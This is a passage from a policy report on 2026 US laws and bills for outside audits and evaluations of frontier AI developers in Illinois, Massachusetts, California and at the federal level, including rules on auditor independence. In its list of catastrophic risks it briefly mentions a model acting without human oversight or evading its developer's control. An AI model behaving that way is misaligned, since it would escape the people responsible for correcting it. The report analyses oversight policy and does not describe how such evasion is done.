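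Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. The developer may remove passages only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

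State officials may therefore see no more of the report than the public does. They can ask for it, but the developer may make the same redactions, and DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the full text. The attorney general might still obtain the full text as evidence in a lawsuit. Legislators exempted full reports from public records requests, so they evidently expected the state to receive them sometimes.

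An earlier version of the bill would have given the state more than the law does. The sponsor filed the first version of the audit clause on May 11, 2026. On May 19, she filed an amendment that changed the clause considerably, and that wording became law.

| | First version, May 11 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Auditing standards | "Best practices" | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
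| Competence and financial independence | No specific rules | Demonstrated competence, no financial interest, no payment by result |
| What counts against the developer | Any noncompliance the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
| Publication | Redacted report, no deadline | Redacted report and summary within 30 days |
| What the state can see on request | Everything, unless federal law requires redaction | The report with the developer's redactions |

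The first version of the bill would have let a developer hire almost anyone as an auditor, but the state could have read nearly everything the auditor wrote. The May 19 amendment sets stricter rules for auditors and lets developers withhold more from the state.

### Penalties and the federal alternative

Only the attorney general can sue under the act. A court can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. A developer breaks the law if it has no audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about its safety practices, or fails to follow its own framework.

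An unfavorable audit report may describe a violation, although the report is not itself one. A frank auditor could therefore supply the evidence for a penalty against the client who hired it, which gives developers a reason to prefer a lenient firm. The act contains no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The state also cannot use a bad audit to delay a release or take a model off the market.

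A developer may be able to satisfy the act by following federal rules instead. The Emergency Management Agency would first have to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. To qualify, the federal rules must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and their requirements for incident reports and independent audits must be at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The developer would then declare that it intends to follow the federal rules, and any breach of them would also violate the Illinois act.

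Under the May 11 version, federal rules without audits could have replaced the Illinois rules on incident reporting, but not the rest of the act. The final clause lets federal rules replace the whole act, but only if they include audits, so developers cannot escape audits through a weaker federal law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 would not qualify because it creates a voluntary scheme without independent audits. Latham & Watkins thinks a future federal framework could qualify if it covered audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

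### A compliant developer and a safe one

The audit covers compliance only with Section 10 of the act, although several law firms describe it as covering the whole act. Section 10 contains the rules on safety frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, misleading statements, and redactions. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor need not check, for example, whether a developer reported an incident to the state within the required 72 hours.

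Under Section 10, a framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside evaluators, and protecting model weights from theft. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because the auditor does not have to evaluate a model's capabilities or judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

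Suppose a company promises in its framework to give every new model 200 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and to add special safeguards if the model gets at least 95% right. Its next model gets 91%, so the company publishes the result and releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. But the questions test only textbook knowledge, and this model is also very good at working out from a novice's description why an experiment failed. Such help could be more useful to someone making a pathogen than any fact in the test, but the company hasn't tested for it.

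The auditor confirms that the company gave the test, recorded the score correctly, published it, and reviewed its framework that year. If the company has also met its other duties under Section 10, the auditor can report that it has substantially complied, even though the model is still dangerous.

Suppose a competitor promises four weeks of outside testing for every model, but stops after three weeks to meet a launch date. Even if its model turns out to be harmless, the auditor may have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Anyone who compared the two audit reports without reading the frameworks would think the competitor was the more dangerous company.

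An auditor could still reveal a good deal about the company with the weak framework:

- The model might have scored 96% on its first attempt, with the company reporting only a second, lower result. The company would then have broken its own rule and probably misled the public.
- The company might have raised its threshold from 90% to 95% after seeing the score. It may do so, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the auditor can check that it did.
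- Its scientists might have warned that the model could coach a novice, while the company told customers that it posed no biological risk. The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.
- The head of safety might have had no power to delay the release, which belongs in the assessment of internal controls.
- The company might have removed the test's weaknesses from a published document and called them trade secrets. The auditor sees the full text and can judge whether the redaction was necessary.

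The auditor must also describe the information reviewed, so an expert reading the report might notice if the company's evidence on biological risk was a single multiple-choice test. These checks address the main weakness of the California law, under which outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer's disclosures are true. Cooley sees the audit as part of a wider move from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work as intended. It compares the requirement to the audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

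Auditors can do little with vague promises, because a developer can hardly break them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes one example: "we may also solicit external expert input". California's draft of July 2025 would have required auditors to identify any part of a framework that was too unclear to check. The Illinois act does not require this, though an auditor may choose to comment. The Center wants other states to go further and set standards for what an adequate framework must contain. Even such standards might not uncover the model's skill at coaching novices. Someone would have to evaluate the model itself, as a Massachusetts proposal of 2026 would require.

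### The same audit for every large developer

The law requires the same yearly audit of every large developer, whatever risk its models pose. A developer whose newest model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations is audited no differently from one whose models are no better at hacking than those anyone can download.

The audit also applies to the company rather than to each model, so a developer with five frontier models needs only one audit a year. A new release or a serious incident does not bring the next audit forward.

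As in California, developers can choose to promise in their frameworks that they will do more outside testing at higher capability thresholds. In Illinois, an auditor would then check whether they had kept the promise, though a company could later change its framework.

The Emergency Management Agency must report on the law by January 1, 2029, and every year after that. It may recommend updates, which could include extra audits for the most dangerous models, but only legislators could add them to the act.

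### Votes, supporters and opponents

According to the legislative tracking service LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, ten days after its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first version of the audit clause. The House approved it by 110 votes to 0 on May 27. Republicans and Democrats sponsored it in both chambers.

Edly-Allen wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law, but that many of them were captive to special interests that profit from a lack of regulation, the Daily Herald reported. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly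 opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, even though it would require both to have yearly audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026), a newspaper column, calls such agreement between legislators and the companies they regulate rare. Developers may have supported the bill partly because they wanted consistent rules across states. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to follow California and New York and so create a "de facto" national standard. This helps explain support for most of the bill, but not for the audit, which neither of those states requires.

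Three technology industry groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, arguing that the audit requirement was premature. On June 2, NetChoice asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike out the audit clause (*Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*, 2026). Pritzker signed the bill with the clause intact.

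### Can anyone carry out the audits?

In testimony to a House committee on May 26, NetChoice (2026) argued that developers could not meet the audit requirement. It said that there were no recognised standards for auditing the safety of frontier models, no established method and no one to certify auditors, and that the bill did not provide a way to create any of these. Developers would therefore need "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits", and could face penalties of up to $3 million if they found none. NetChoice asked legislators to drop the audit requirement, or to commission an independent study first and require audits only once the necessary standards and auditors existed.

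Some of NetChoice's testimony was wrong or exaggerated. The $3 million limit applies only to repeat violations. Companies with revenue of $500 million or less need no audit, though NetChoice warned that compliance costs would hurt start-ups most. NetChoice also criticised a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of risks to children. Neither is in the enacted text, which the Senate had passed five days before the testimony and the House did not change.

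However, auditors are in short supply. Malackowski and Malackowski write that the act "describes a profession that does not exist". According to Latham & Watkins, there will be few auditors to choose from because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires.

Supporters of the audit, such as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reply that the delay until 2028 gives developers, regulators and auditors enough time to prepare, and that the law will itself encourage people to develop the missing expertise and methods. The requirement starts almost 18 months after the signing. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before then.

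The Center also replies that the audit requires less than its opponents claim. Experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety, but an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test and acted on the score without settling that question. Cybersecurity auditors already do similar work when they compare a company's written rules with its records and interview its staff. Latham & Watkins suggests that cybersecurity audit firms could learn what they need to know about frontier models by 2028.

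This largely answers the claim that the audits are impossible, but they may still be inconsistent. Suppose a developer carries out 11 of the 12 tests it promised. One auditor might call the missing test a material deviation, while another might find that the developer substantially complied. Without shared standards, both could defend their conclusions, and the developer could hire the more lenient firm the next year.

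The act does not expressly direct any state body to write those standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes that the Emergency Management Agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The New York bill of May 2026 would go further by requiring a state office to accredit verifiers and write rules for them.

Illinois also has no exemption, as the EU code does, for developers who look for an evaluator and can't find one. A large developer that cannot find a suitable auditor in 2028 will be breaking the law, although the attorney general could decide not to sue. This rule gives new auditing firms a more reliable market, but if too few appear, it will also increase the pressure on legislators to delay the audits. *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* (Miller, 2026) reported the day after the signing that technology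 lobbyists already planned to seek changes before the act takes effect.

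## Massachusetts, July to December 2026: a proposal to have the models themselves evaluated

The Illinois law requires an auditor to check whether a developer keeps its promises, but it does not require anyone to evaluate the models. In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate approved rules that would require both. Outsiders would audit each large developer once a year and evaluate its models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The House has not agreed to these rules. They will expire unless both chambers pass a common version by January 5, 2027, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

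### From a study to a duty

The rules are part of a $575 million economic development bill that also covers housing, electric bicycles and concert tickets. The House passed its version on July 8 by 148 votes to 2, according to the bill tracker PRIA's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* would have added rules on frontier models to the House bill, but the version that passed has none.

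The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178* (2026) contained a chapter on frontier AI that the Senate's budget committee added on July 16. The chapter closely followed California's SB 53, including its thresholds for compute and revenue, and did not require audits. A nine-person commission would have studied whether outside auditors could check developers' compliance and judge whether their precautions were good enough. It would also have considered how much computing power, revenue or research spending should bring closer scrutiny, and reported by March 1, 2027. NetChoice had asked Illinois legislators for a similar study before they required any audits.

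A week later, Senator Michael Rush proposed deleting the commission and requiring audits and evaluations straight away. This was amendment 471, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate's press release *Economic Development Bill* (2026) lists it among the adopted amendments. Senators passed the whole bill just after midnight on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The Senate then reprinted the committee's bill with all the adopted amendments as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment S.3228* (2026), which has the AI chapter in Section 164.

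### An audit of promises and an evaluation of danger

Amendment 471 creates a public document, the risk report, in which a large developer must assess the catastrophic risks from its models as a whole. The developer must update it at least every 180 days. The report must describe what the models can do, the main ways they could cause a catastrophe, the developer's precautions, and how much risk remains. It must give enough evidence and reasoning for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion". Each new report must also compare the level of every type of risk with that in the previous report.

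The yearly audit covers the developer's other duties, such as following its framework and publishing reports on new models. The audit clause copies the Illinois one almost word for word. It leaves out the risk report, which the evaluators review instead.

| | Compliance audit | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the developer followed its framework and the disclosure rules? | How dangerous are the models, and is the risk report sound? |
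| Frequency | Once a year | At least every 120 days, with an evaluator hired within 30 days of each risk report |
| Access | Unredacted documents and other necessary materials | The same, plus the most capable models and answers to relevant questions |
| Publication | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it | Evaluator publishes a redacted report within 30 days of delivering it |
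| Copy to the attorney general | Redacted report | Not required |

The evaluation would fill the largest gap in the Illinois law. A Massachusetts evaluator would have to assess biological risk independently, and could find that a model helps novices troubleshoot failed experiments even if the company never tested for that.

### What evaluators must assess

Evaluators must consider each type of catastrophic risk. Under the definition in the committee's bill, a catastrophe must come from a single incident in which a frontier model:

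- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This list is narrower than the EU code's list of four risks. It omits the manipulation of large populations, and it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts largely on its own. If a criminal directs a model through each step of an attack, the developer could argue that a human was overseeing the model and that evaluators therefore need not consider the case.

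Amendment 471 also requires evaluators to assess how far the models can automate AI research and development. Automated research could make a catastrophe more likely. If models do most of a company's research, new capabilities may appear faster than its staff can test for them, and the staff may understand less of how the next model was built. Evaluators must therefore consider whether automation increases the other risks or makes them harder to monitor and reduce.

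Their other main task is to review the developer's latest risk report. They must assess whether the report is complete, whether the developer's method is rigorous, whether the redactions in the public version are appropriate, and how much those redactions matter. They must also report whether they disagree with any of its claims, including the overall level of each risk. The EU code leaves the judgement of overall risk to the developer. In Massachusetts, a company could still conclude that its model was safe enough, but readers would learn if the evaluator disagreed.

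The Massachusetts Senate describes these evaluations as "in-depth, independent safety testing", but the amendment requires an "assessment" and does not expressly require the evaluator to run tests. An evaluator could perhaps rely mostly on the company's own results, though readers of the report would be able to see this, because it must describe the evaluator's methods and the information reviewed.

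The right of access covers the developer's "most capable frontier models", whether or not the public can use them. The amendment does not mention model weights, a minimum time for testing or versions without safeguards. Evaluators are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, so they could argue that they need a version without safeguards, but a developer could dispute this. The developer may impose reasonable security rules, such as a ban on copying documents.

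A developer can split the work among several evaluators, so experts on pathogens need not also judge hacking skills. Together the evaluators must cover everything, and each must state clearly which part they assessed.

### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a new model internally before they release it. Under amendment 471, such a model belongs in the risk report if its capabilities "materially exceed" those of any frontier model the developer has released. The natural reading is that it must exceed the most capable of them. California's law requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they manage the risks from internal use, but they send the state only confidential summaries of their assessments of those risks, so the public may never learn how dangerous a particular internal model is.

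Suppose a company that sells model P publishes a risk report on January 1. On January 10, it gives its engineers a much stronger model, Q, to write code and run experiments. The company can wait until June 30 to cover Q in a risk report, and by then its engineers may have used Q to help build Q's successor. The state might learn about Q sooner, because the committee's bill requires large developers to send the attorney general summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Evaluators might also examine Q sooner, since they can see the most capable models.

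A company could dispute whether its risk report has to cover Q. It might claim that Q is only slightly better than P, that Q is better at programming but no more dangerous, or that a trial by ten engineers is not internal deployment. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which doesn't settle when a company has deployed a model to its own staff. The evaluator's review is a check on such claims, because a risk report that wrongly omits Q is incomplete.

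### One year of reports and evaluations

Suppose the rules are in force and a developer publishes a risk report on January 1, 2029. It uses all the time the amendment allows at every step, so its next risk reports appear on June 30 and December 27. The amendment does not specify how long an evaluation should take. If each takes 60 days from the day the developer hires the evaluator, the year looks like this:

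| Reason for the evaluation | Evaluator hired by | Developer gets the report | Public version by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report of January 1 | January 31 | April 1 | May 1 |
| 120 days since the last evaluation began | May 31 | July 30 | August 29 |
| Risk report of June 30 | July 30 | September 28 | October 28 |
| 120 days since the last evaluation began | November 27 | January 26, 2030 | February 25, 2030 |

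The yearly audit comes on top of this, on its own timetable.

This developer needs four evaluations a year, although descriptions of the proposal usually mention one every four months, or three a year. Risk reports come every 180 days and evaluations every 120, so an evaluation that follows a risk report cannot also cover the whole gap until the next one. A developer that published a risk report every 120 days would need only three evaluations, each meeting both deadlines. The amendment leaves unclear whether the 120 days run from the start or the end of an evaluation. If they run from the end, this developer would need only two evaluations a year, because each 120-day deadline would fall on the same day as the deadline set by a risk report.

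A new model does not change the schedule, which depends on the calendar and on risk reports. If the developer in the example released a powerful model on October 1, 2029, just after the third evaluation ended, outsiders might not start examining it until November 27. The public might not see their findings until February 25, almost five months after the release. Under the EU code, a developer without an exemption would have needed an outside evaluation before the release.

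### Would evaluations delay useful models?

OpenAI opposes the evaluations, warning that they will slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators fear (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

The text gives this argument little support. As in California, a large developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, but it can state in the report that no outside evaluators were involved. Neither the committee's AI chapter nor amendment 471 requires a developer to delay a release until an evaluator has started, finished or approved anything. Ryan also reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. A company that finished a model in mid-October for finding flaws in hospital software could give it to hospitals as soon as it published its report, and evaluators would examine it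 later.

Evaluations might still cause delays in practice. Engineers would have to prepare access and answer questions several times a year, perhaps in the same weeks as a launch. A company that knew an evaluator was about to publish a serious warning might also hold back a model until it had fixed the problem, partly for fear of lawsuits if someone was hurt. But the company would be choosing to wait, and that delay may be good.

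A government can delay a release more directly, as federal officials did when they asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The Massachusetts Senate's proposal has no comparable provision.

The proposal may be too weak, because a developer that fails to hire an evaluator might not be fined. The penalty clause in the Massachusetts Legislature's committee bill sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It applies to developers that fail to publish or transmit a required document, make prohibited statements, fail to report an incident, or break their own framework. It does not mention failing to hire an evaluator, and amendment 471 does not add it. The attorney general could argue that a developer without an evaluator has failed to publish the link to the evaluator's report, which the amendment requires, but a court might decide that a link is not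 a document. In Illinois, a developer that has no audit clearly breaks the law.

### The dispute among the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois audit, but they disagree about the Massachusetts proposal. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes the dispute, in which Google sides with OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* adds that two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, support the proposal, and that the Secure AI Project has written to the legislators negotiating the final bill.

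OpenAI wants Massachusetts to follow Illinois so that states have uniform rules. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, told Ryan that different rules do not make anyone safer: "It just means confusion." Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison shows how much more work an evaluation involves, but it also implies that Illinois does not require anyone to examine the models themselves.

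The audits should cause little confusion, since the two states' clauses are nearly identical and one auditor could probably do the work for both. The evaluations add a duty without contradicting any Illinois rule. But several states could require their own evaluations, with different schedules and definitions, and that would cause real trouble. PYMNTS reported in September that California legislators were advancing measures on AI audits, and according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

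OpenAI has a better point about federal rules. It wrote to Massachusetts legislators on August 18 and 19 and later said it wanted independent assessments handled at the federal level, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a short summary of The Information's article. The committee's bill would let equivalent federal rules replace its section on incident reporting, but not the rest of the chapter. If Congress required equally strict evaluations, a developer would still need separate ones for Massachusetts. Illinois avoided this by letting equivalent federal rules replace its whole act. A similar clause in Massachusetts would address much of OpenAI's objection and keep the evaluations in place until such federal rules existed.

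According to Shopifreaks, Google objects that there are no testing standards yet, so neither the results nor compliance would be predictable. This is largely true, because the amendment requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards but names none for evaluations. Two qualified evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model's risk. The attorney general must publish standards for evaluators' qualifications as part of a plan due within a year of the act taking effect, but the first evaluations may happen before then.

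But a developer cannot fail an evaluation as it can an audit, because no fine depends on the evaluator's verdict. Inconsistent results would therefore mainly cause embarrassment. They could also be useful, because published disagreements would show where the methods are weakest. However, the public may mistake one evaluator's uncertain judgement for settled fact.

Ryan reports that Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". It is probably the strongest of the state proposals and laws, since California, New York and Illinois do not require anyone outside the company to assess how dangerous a model is. Calling it the clearest is harder to defend, because the text does not define internal deployment, may not penalise a company that skips its evaluations, and has conflicting start dates.

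### Start dates and the talks with the House

Amendment 471 created the conflict by moving the start of the whole AI chapter from January 1, 2028 to July 1, 2027, but setting January 1, 2027 as the start for audits and evaluations. Those two duties would therefore begin six months before the chapter that contains them. If legislators passed the bill on the last day of the session, January 1, 2027 would already have passed. July 1, 2027 is more workable, but even that date would bring Massachusetts audits into force six months before those in Illinois. A company that had only recently become a large developer would get 180 days to prepare.

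The House rejected the Senate's version on July 30, and both chambers appointed negotiators the same day. The Senate chose Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, along with Senators Michael Rodrigues and Durant. The House chose Representatives Michlewitz, Fiola and Soter. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explains that new rules let legislators hold formal sessions after the end of July on bills that come out of such negotiations.

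The talks were still stuck on December 3, according to Mendelsohn. Michlewitz, who chairs the House budget committee, said legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation. Rodrigues, his Senate counterpart, was optimistic. Governor Maura Healey, whose original proposal did not include the AI rules, would also have to accept them.

AI is a small part of what the negotiators must settle. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026) counts 365 policy sections in the Senate's bill, 105 more than in the House's. The negotiators could therefore drop the evaluations in a trade over housing or taxes, without a separate vote. They could also drop the evaluations but keep the audits, as OpenAI would prefer, and Massachusetts would then have much the same audit law as Illinois.

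## Who may evaluate and who pays: auditor rules and proposals of 2026

A law that requires outside audits or evaluations achieves little if developers can hire lenient firms to do them. The Illinois law and the Massachusetts proposal forbid fees that depend on the result and financial ties between auditor and developer, but the developer still chooses the firm and can choose another one next year. A firm that earns $2 million a year from one developer, and has few other possible clients, has reason not to offend that developer, even if its fee is fixed.

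Stricter rules on independence can worsen the shortage of evaluators. Many people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a leading developer or may want to. A law that excluded all of them might leave few people to do the work.

### What happens when companies pay their own auditors

Most of the evidence comes from other industries. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the bill. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a randomised trial, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For two years, about half of 473 plants followed new rules:

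- Each plant got an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation among plants. The researchers changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much each change mattered.

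These results carry over best to compliance audits. A second auditor can check whether a company ran a test it had promised, just as one can check a reading from a chimney. Independent evaluations are harder to check. A second team could repeat some of the tests, but two honest and competent teams may still disagree about how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and it makes little sense to pay evaluators for accuracy if nobody knows the right answer.

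Random assignment also requires more than one eligible evaluator. If only three organisations can assess whether a model might escape human control, and two are ruled out because they recently worked for the developer, only one remains. A central fund would be easier to copy because it works with any number of evaluators and any method. However, the effect on honesty might be smaller than in Gujarat, because an AI evaluator with a scientific reputation may have more to lose from a false report.

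In the technology industry, for example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the 12 months before it, must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it, and may audit the same company for at most ten years in a row.

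Platforms published the first of these audits in late 2024. Most had hired large accounting firms. Several received a negative overall opinion, which shows that auditors will sometimes criticise the company that pays them. But some auditors gave no opinion on matters the European Commission was already investigating, which were among those the public most needed to know about. Auditors also had few detailed standards to follow, so their results were hard to compare.

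Illinois may well see the same pattern, because its auditors will also check legal compliance without detailed standards. We can learn less from the platform audits about independent evaluation. An accounting firm can check whether a platform has a working complaints system, but it would need very different experts to judge whether a model can design a pathogen. The Commission can also run its own investigation of a platform if an audit seems too lenient, whereas Illinois has no agency with similar technical powers over AI models.

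Independent auditors can do nothing if companies decide for themselves that no audit is due. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. An employer could avoid the audit by concluding that its tool did not influence hiring decisions enough to count. The Center warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

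### California's register and designated evaluators

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI in California. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate expert assessors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors.

Both respond to the failure of earlier audit requirements. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists California bills that would have required audits of frontier models, chatbots for children, health-care AI and automated decisions. None had become law with the requirement intact. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct audits, what standards they must follow, and how to keep them independent.

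Its evidence was a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wrote it to oppose AB 1405, the bill to register auditors. Industry's complaint about missing rules was therefore partly an argument against a bill that would have begun to supply them. But the complaint was largely accurate, and the final laws address parts of it.

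#### How an auditor can become an IVO

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It sets no deadline for designating the first IVO, so California may still have none when the Illinois audits begin that same day.

An applicant must explain its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess a model's risks, has enough technical experts, and manages conflicts of interest. An IVO may take payment at market rates from a company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The IVO must not depend on that company for operations or management. The agency must also have procedures for considering whether to suspend an IVO over poor work, false statements, conflicts of interest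 or weak cybersecurity.

The June version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and a higher one for safety. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care, finance and cybersecurity. The final law has no commission. When the agency decides who qualifies, it will consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

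Under this arrangement, IVOs propose their own methods and the state judges whether the applicants are good enough. Methods can then improve without a new law, but a developer could choose the IVO with the easiest tests.

The law states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. In his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the scheme voluntary but also claims that it puts the expert group's recommendation of outside evaluation into law. But the law only makes evaluators easier to find and trust. The expert group wanted outsiders to look for dangers that developers miss, and a developer that expects bad findings has the least reason to invite them.

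If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A careful developer could benefit by using the audit to help show that it took reasonable precautions.

#### The register of auditors

The register must open by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by a campaign group, describes the rule too broadly, as a ban on any AI audit by an unregistered firm. The rule probably applies to a firm that checks whether a developer has the controls to follow its safety framework, as SB 53 requires,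 but probably not to a scientist who tests whether a model gives dangerous advice about viruses.

Auditors must tell the state which laws they audit under, which certifications they hold and what standards they apply. The state publishes these details but need not test an auditor's skill before registration. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

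The law also contains rules on conflicts of interest:

- Auditors may not have financial, business or employment ties likely to impair their independence.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a control system they designed for the company.
- They may not assign someone who worked on the subject of the audit for the company in the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they take part in the audit.

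Legislators weakened the last rule, which in an earlier version banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor can ask the company for a job within days of signing a favourable report. The longer ban might have discouraged some experts from becoming auditors, since AI developers are among their most likely future employers. But the hope of a job can influence an auditor just as a fee can. The New York bill of May 2026 would let the state impose a temporary ban.

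AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from its detailed rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's own standards. The exemption should help accounting firms enter the market, but those standards were not written for judging dangerous AI models.

Registered auditors must describe in their reports any important gaps in their evidence or access. The report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Running the register may be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme.

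Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step toward a system with more required audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction.

A 2026 Virginia law, HB 797, directed a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend legislation. Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. If the commission recommends licensing without a duty to hire licensed evaluators, Virginia would have much the same gap as California.

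### The federal proposal: from the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made CAISI, the federal testing centre, license IVOs as well. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have had to hire IVOs to check whether they complied with the law and took adequate precautions. The reviews would have taken place twice a year. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the reviews as a check before a model reaches the market, but two reviews a year would not have ensured that every model was checked before its release.

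On July 23, the two representatives introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would no longer have CAISI license IVOs, but would give that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill defines frontier models by the same compute threshold as California and Illinois, and divides their developers into three tiers.

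| Tier | Additional criteria over the previous 36 months, affiliates included | Main duty of outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Disclose how far third parties helped assess each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also a yearly compliance audit |
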